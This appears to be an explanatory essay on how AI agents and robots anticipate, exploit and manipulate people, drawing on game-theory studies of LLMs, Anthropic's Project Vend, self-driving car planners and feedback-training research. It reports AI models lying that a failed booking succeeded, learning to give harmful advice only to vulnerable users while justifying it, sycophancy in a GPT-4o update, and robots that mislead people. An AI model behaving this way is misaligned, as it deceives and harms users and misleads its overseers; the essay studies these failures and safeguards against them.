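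When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's next move, its predictions were correct from the fifth round on, but it didn't use them when choosing its own moves. When it had to make a prediction before each choice, it began taking turns from about the fifth round. The researchers then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4. When GPT-4 predicted first, both players chose the same option more often in the Battle of the Sexes, and people scored higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, with no clear change in people's scores.

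Predicting the other player can also help a model exploit them. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a small DeepSeek reasoning model that played 30-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing how long they would last. In one game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in the remaining 23. Pedestrians behave similarly once they learn that a car will always stop.

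To see how the model reached such decisions, the researchers interrupted its written reasoning after each sentence and checked its belief about the opponent and its planned action. In one round, it settled on the belief that the opponent always cooperated, and its planned action switched to defecting within about five sentences. Across 250 games, the model's belief tended to change before its planned action did.

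The same model often misjudged opponents that would have rewarded cooperation. When the opponent copied the model's previous move, the model's final guess about the opponent's strategy was wrong in almost half the rounds. In 94.6% of those cases, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning. After both sides had defected several times, it increasingly concluded that the opponent always defects, although the opponent was copying the model's own defections.

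Newer models differ widely in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in games that reward cooperation.

| Model | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | In the last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
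| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperated, but rarely with a player who had just defected. An opponent could still exploit it in the last round, when it often cooperated and could no longer retaliate. Llama 3.3 70B was easier to exploit. It cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), so an opponent gained by defecting.

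Affonso's games of risk, which include chicken, most resemble the pedestrian's situation. 20 of the 25 models hardly ever took the risky option in these games. An opponent who knew this could take the risky option and expect most of them to yield, although Affonso doesn't report the results for chicken separately.

A model that refuses to cooperate with a defector in a game may still give a customer an undeserved refund. In the game, the model is told that the other player has defected, while the customer sends a friendly message with a reason for the refund. Affonso also found that models that cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma didn't demand less when bargaining. Developers therefore need to test an agent on the kind of pressure it will face.

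### Does it help to refuse now and then?

In the earlier example of chicken, a car that pressed on just 0.2% of the time could make a pedestrian wait, because a crash would be so bad for the pedestrian. But a customer whose request fails loses only the time spent asking. Suppose asking for a $5 discount takes ten seconds, or five cents of time at $18 an hour. Asking is worthwhile if the agent gives in more than 1% of the time, so the agent would have to refuse at least 99% of requests before people stopped asking.

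The shop could penalize asking for a discount, for example by refusing to sell the item at all to a customer whose request the agent turns down. If a customer would gain $3 at full price and $8 with the discount, asking is worthwhile only when the agent gives in more than 37.5% of the time. But the shop would lose a sale whenever it carried out the threat, so it would have to program the agent in advance to do so. The penalty would also punish honest customers for asking a reasonable question. None of these experiments tested whether occasional refusals discourage people from trying.

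Telling an agent to be tough doesn't reliably get its user a better deal. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where Claude agents traded employees' belongings, some participants asked for aggressive bargaining. Their agents were no more likely to sell an item and didn't pay less when buying. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set higher initial asking prices.

Firm limits work differently, because ordinary code can enforce them whatever the agent agrees to. If the program allows at most $20 of concessions a day, customers can't talk the shop into giving away more. The limit has to cover every kind of concession, or customers will get refunds instead of discounts, as they did from Seymour Cash. People who discover the limit may also treat it as a budget to use up. The closest evidence is that mandatory procedures helped in Project Vend, but Anthropic didn't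 compare shops with and without a strict limit.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of security for agents that handle money, describes a draft standard with spending limits and a way to withdraw an agent's authority. It also describes a level of autonomy at which the agent makes only pre-approved kinds of payment and people approve the exceptions. This arrangement helps only if exceptions are rare enough for people to read them, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic inserted into the testers' coding sessions.

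A shop can also keep a record of who has asked for what. An agent that recognises a customer can refuse a tenth refund claim even if each claim sounds reasonable by itself. Anthropic gave Claude software for this in the second phase but didn't report its effect separately. The record helps little if customers can open new accounts freely, so the shop also needs a way to check identity.

An agent's reputation for firmness can disappear when its developer changes the model. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's models became more cooperative over time. After an update, both the company that uses an agent and the people who deal with it may have to relearn how it behaves.

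Seymour Cash, a second agent that reviewed the shopkeeper's concessions as a safeguard, blocked only about one request in nine. Anthropic attributes this partly to Cash running on the same model as the shopkeeper and sharing its blind spots. Suppose 10% of false claims fool each of two agents. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the claims fool both, but if they make the same mistakes, 10% do. A supervisor would probably do better if it ran on a different model and saw the order records but not the customer's plea.

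*The Price of Agreement* (2026) provides some evidence for this kind of check, reporting that filtering with a language model somewhat reduced sycophancy in financial agents. The agents went wrong more often when their input hinted at a user's preference than when the user openly contradicted them, so a check that looks only for arguments would miss much of the problem.

Training the agent itself has given mixed results. In the same study, models trained on adversarial examples still did worse when the input contained such preferences. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect the interests of the person they represent, in situations such as renting a home or buying a car. It cites earlier work in which training made models both better at resisting misleading pressure and more open to valid corrections. A higher d′ measures this combination, which a stricter rule alone can't achieve.

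### One trick can work on every copy

A program can send the same message to thousands of agents for almost nothing, whereas a pedestrian can step in front of only one car at a time and risks injury each time. If 1,000 shops use the same model with similar instructions, a message that gets a $5 discount from one will probably work on many others. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that agents based on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons.

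An agent that usually refuses can still be easy to exploit, because trying again takes so little effort. If it refuses 95% of improper requests and each reply is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A shop can limit this by counting attempts across conversations, which is another reason to check identity.

A company also has advantages in protecting a language-model agent that it lacks with a self-driving car. It can log every conversation, find the messages that successfully exploited the agent, and correct all copies at once. It can delay an unusual refund until a person has reviewed it, while a car has to respond to a pedestrian within seconds.

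In Project Vend, Claude and Seymour Cash were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions that a customer would buy months later. Another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan. Anthropic's staff also restored Cash as chief executive after Claude had announced that Mihir held the job. Both mistakes were easy to undo because people noticed them early.

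Mao and colleagues point out that payments in digital currency are often irreversible, and some agents already control such money directly. One safeguard is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has received what was promised. They cite an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform had paid each other over $3 million without escrow. Some escrow systems use another agent to judge whether the seller has delivered, but people can also try to pressure or deceive that agent.

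## When does anticipating people's reactions become manipulating them?

A planner that maximises its own reward will use any predicted human reaction that raises that reward. Sadigh's 2016 planner merges because its model predicts that another driver will brake, and its formula treats braking out of politeness the same as braking in alarm. Cars that first predicted what people would do and then planned around it seldom made people yield like this, because they mostly kept out of the way.

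Some researchers have used such planners to steer drivers deliberately. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018) did this in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* to fit more cars on a road. A self-driving car can follow more closely than a person can, but only behind another self-driving car. Suppose cars are 4 m long and keep a gap of 30 m, or 11 m when one self-driving car follows another. If half the cars are self-driving and they arrive in random order, a kilometre of lane holds about 34 cars. If the self-driving cars all travel together, it holds about 41.

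In Lazar and colleagues' method, a self-driving car slows down in front of a human driver until the driver changes lanes, so that self-driving cars can travel in a group. They acknowledge that this kind of planning can "manipulate" drivers. Their objective includes how many cars fit on the road but not the annoyance of drivers who are made to change lanes. They tested the method only on simulated drivers.

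In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), a self-driving car uses the same manoeuvre for the benefit of the driver behind it. In the simulation, the driver prefers to travel at 25 m/s but is following the self-driving car at 20 m/s. A car that only observed the driver estimated the preferred speed at 19.9 m/s, while one that varied its own driving to see how the driver responded estimated 23.6 m/s. The second car then braked to block the driver, who changed to the faster lane and sped up by 20%. Much of that gain came from no longer being behind the self-driving car, which might instead have moved out of the way.

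In both cases, the driver sees a car braking for no obvious reason. Neither car can ask whether the driver minds, and the manoeuvre alone doesn't show whom it is meant to help.

### Charging the car for the inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, noticed that cars were becoming aggressive as planners got better at using people's reactions. Their remedy was to make the car pay for the inconvenience it causes:

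car's total cost = C_self + λ · max{0, C_H − C_alt}

*C_self* covers the car's own goals, such as safety and speed. *C_H* is the driver's cost given what the car does, and *C_alt* is what that cost would otherwise have been. The weight λ sets how much the difference between them counts in the car's decisions.

In the made-up merge from earlier, the car moved over by *c* and the driver slowed by *b*, at a cost to the driver of *b*² + 2(*b* − *c*)². If the driver slows by the amount that minimizes this cost, it comes to 2*c*²/3, which is zero when the car stays in its lane. The table shows what the car does as λ rises.

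| λ | How far the car moves over | Car's own reward | Driver's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.07 |

A little courtesy is worthwhile here. Raising λ from 0 to 1 leaves the car 0.13 worse off and the driver 0.33 better off. Beyond λ = 1, each further gain for the driver requires a larger loss for the car.

In Sun and colleagues' simulations, a courteous car left a larger gap when it merged in front of a driver, and merged behind the driver instead if they were going fast enough. A selfish car turned left in front of an oncoming driver, who had to brake, while a courteous one waited.

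Whether a self-driving car has to yield can depend on which alternative its behavior is compared with. Suppose a driver wants to turn right into the car's path. If the alternative is that the car carries on as before, the driver would have had to slow down anyway, so the car doesn't have to yield and goes first. If the alternative is that the car isn't there, or that it does all it can to help, it has to yield.

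The car gets no credit for leaving the driver better off than the alternative, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But it may still take extra steps to prevent a loss. In one scene, a courteous car inconvenienced one road user to help another, backing up to block a vehicle behind it so that an oncoming driver could pass undisturbed.

Real drivers seem to behave somewhat courteously too. Sun and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to learn two cost functions, one with the courtesy term and one without, from 100 of 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. On the other 53, the cost function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to the ones people had driven. This result is better evidence than the fit to the first 100, because adding a term nearly always improves the fit to the data a model learns from.

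"Courteous Autonomous Cars" leaves open the value of λ, the weight a car gives to the inconvenience it causes another driver. A designer could learn it from human drivers, but people may not want automated cars to be only as considerate as the average driver. The study also considered courtesy toward only one person, and a car on a busy road would have to decide whom to inconvenience.

### A robot that carries one plate

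The courtesy term penalises a car for making things harder for someone, but not for misleading them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows how a robot can benefit from misleading a person, even though nobody programmed it to deceive.

A robot and a person are setting a table in two turns, and on each turn one of them can bring up to two plates. Each gets a point for every plate on the table at the end. Whoever brings *u* plates in a turn loses θu² points for effort, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The person doesn't know the robot's θ.

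On a single turn, the robot earns 2 − 4θ for bringing two plates and 1 − θ for bringing one. A robot that simply did its best on that turn would bring one plate only if θ were between 1/3 and 1. A person who sees the robot bring one plate, and trusts that it is doing its best, concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings the next two plates.

| What the robot does | Plates on the table | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
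|---|---|---|---|
| Brings two plates each turn | 4 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Brings one plate, then none | 3 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 and the person loses 2. A person who starts with no idea of the robot's θ ends up carrying plates even if they reason correctly about the robot's incentives. Someone who was already fairly confident that carrying was easy for the robot avoids this.

A misleading action can also help both sides. In another simulation, a robot and a person pushed a table toward a goal, and the robot first pulled it the wrong way. The person took over, and both did better by their own objectives than when the robot pushed straightforwardly. The person had at first greatly underestimated how strongly the robot's objective penalized effort, so part of what the pull conveyed was true.

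Losey and Sadigh then asked ten people to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. In half the trials, the robot followed a simple rule inspired by their model and unbalanced the pendulum at the start. People worked more in those trials, but the pendulum was upright less of the time. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 whether the robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright, they gave this robot 3.45 and the robot that always helped 5.60, although both had that goal. Participants were about equally confident that they understood each robot, so they didn't realize they had been misled.

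The researchers suggest using this approach in rehabilitation, where patients recover less well if a robot does too much for them. A patient might well approve of a robot that holds back, but the therapist could get the patient's agreement first by explaining that the robot will sometimes do less than it can. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would still work on a patient who knows this.

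### Learning which users to mislead

Developers can train a chatbot directly on its users' ratings. Unlike the planners above, this training needs no explicit model of the user. The chatbot tries different replies, and the training makes the well-rated ones more likely, regardless of why people liked them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Within a few rounds of training, the model was behaving in ways that its safety training had mostly prevented.

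In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them.

Most real users wouldn't reward such advice, so the researchers had only some of the simulated users approve of it. When only 2% of users approved, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice almost only to them, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Sadigh's probing car also learned to tell two kinds of drivers apart, but it backed off when it found a distracted one.

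Harm to so few people is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations are harmful, someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none. Standard tests can also miss the harm because their questions don't contain the cues that trigger it. After training in which such users made up 2% of the total, the model scored about the same as before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the model's test scores but hardly reduced its harmful advice. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training stopped the booking model from lying about its success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot.

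Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning. It nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, so a developer who asked whether it was acting in users' interests would probably have got a reassuring answer.

These results come from small models that are long out of date. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, and they approved of harmful replies because the researchers had instructed them to. So the study is good evidence about what training does when such users exist, but it provides no evidence about how common they are.

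Later experiments suggest that the problem has sources other than ratings. In Pan and colleagues' bargaining study, agents sometimes misled or pressured their own users, although these tactics didn't lead to better deals.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

A similar kind of feedback contributed to a failure with real users in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI rolled out the update over 24 and 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

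The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and didn't report a test isolating the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's shorter note, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

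Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". The user trial could hardly have revealed the problem, since it measured much the same approval that the training had raised, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

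OpenAI promised to add such tests, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good. Williams and colleagues trained a model that singled out vulnerable people, whereas OpenAI's account describes one that was too agreeable in general and doesn't report any such targeting.

### Which of a person's preferences count?

Rewarding an AI for what people really want, instead of what they click on, still leaves a problem, because what people want can change and the AI can change it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of the person the AI should then try to satisfy. Dragan co-wrote this paper and the studies on courtesy and user feedback.

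In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first Bob doesn't want to see them, and he rates being left alone at 10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who rates seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his original preferences.

Suppose the AI makes this choice five times. The table adds up the ratings according to whose judgement counts.

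| Who judges | AI always leaves Bob alone | AI always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 50 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 |

If the AI counts Bob's feelings at each moment, it accepts one rating of −100 to get four of 100. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks over a long period work roughly like this. Chatbot training is closer to the last row, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds.

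Letting Bob's original self decide doesn't always solve the problem. If Bob is already a believer when the AI first learns his preferences, the rule would require the AI to keep him one, even if he later has doubts.

Looking less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. An AI that considered only Bob's next rating would leave him alone, but it might also choose misleading headlines that people click on and later regret. An AI that looked further ahead would avoid those headlines because users would eventually stop trusting it.

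The researchers then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she is exercising, she is glad and wants the nudges to continue. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No rule based only on the numbers can do both, because they are identical in the two cases.

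The model leaves out facts that could matter, such as whether the AI is telling the truth. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is incomplete but doubt that anyone could list everything relevant in advance. They compare eight rules and find that each either allows influence people might object to or is too cautious to be useful. Their own most careful rule lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about rates the result at least as highly as inaction. With these numbers, the AI would not influence Bob under that rule, but it would also never get Diana off the couch.

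### Judging the result or the method

Any useful adviser or teacher changes people, so one view is that an agent should aim for the influence people would endorse. On a good day, Diana could tell her trainer to push her on bad days. This handles her case better than any row in the table because she is judging the change itself. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings in their model can't express that kind of preference.

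It is hard to decide when to ask people whether they endorse a change. Bob would refuse beforehand and approve afterwards, and people often can't judge a change they haven't yet experienced. An agent that predicts their endorsement instead of asking may be wrong, and training on approval biases its errors toward predicting that they would endorse the change.

A stricter view rules out certain methods, such as deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, however good the expected result. People can't object to influence they don't know about, so they can't correct an agent that is wrong about what is good for them. The therapy model's reasoning gives this view some support, because an agent that can justify nearly anything as good for the user shouldn't be trusted to decide when a lie is justified.

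A ban on manipulative methods has to define them, and a definition that covers every false impression would be too broad. A robot that exaggerates its reach to show which cup it will pick up gives a slightly false impression of how it normally moves, but this wrongs nobody. The ban also permits honest influence that does harm, such as sincere praise for a terrible business plan.

For a bargaining agent, the two views can lead to different answers. In the earlier sale, the seller's cost is 60 and the buyer would pay up to 100. If the buyer's agent invents a rival offer and gets the price down from 80 to 65, the seller still makes 5, more than if the agent had never turned up. A courtesy term with that baseline wouldn't penalise the lie, but a ban on deception would. The ban would still let the agent open low, keep its limit private or walk away.

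The endorsement test is harder to apply here because no seller wants a lower price. The agent could instead ask whether the seller would consider its method fair bargaining. Most sellers would probably think a low opening offer is fair. They would be less likely to think it fair for an agent to find out that their rent was due the next day and stall until they panicked.

An advising agent has less excuse for pressuring the user, since it is supposed to be on their side. If influence is acceptable when the user endorses it, the agent should ask early what the user wants help changing, and check later whether that has changed. If acceptability depends on the method of influence, the agent must also report its own failures and mention the risks of what it recommends, even when the user would rate it higher for leaving them out.

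Reading an agent's messages often isn't enough to tell whether it meets either standard. The booking model learned to ask users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A good travel agent might ask the same thing, but the model's question was manipulative because the model asked it to avoid admitting that the booking had failed. A developer can test for this by running the same conversation with a working booking tool. If the agent no longer mentions the weather, it wasn't giving advice in the original conversation.
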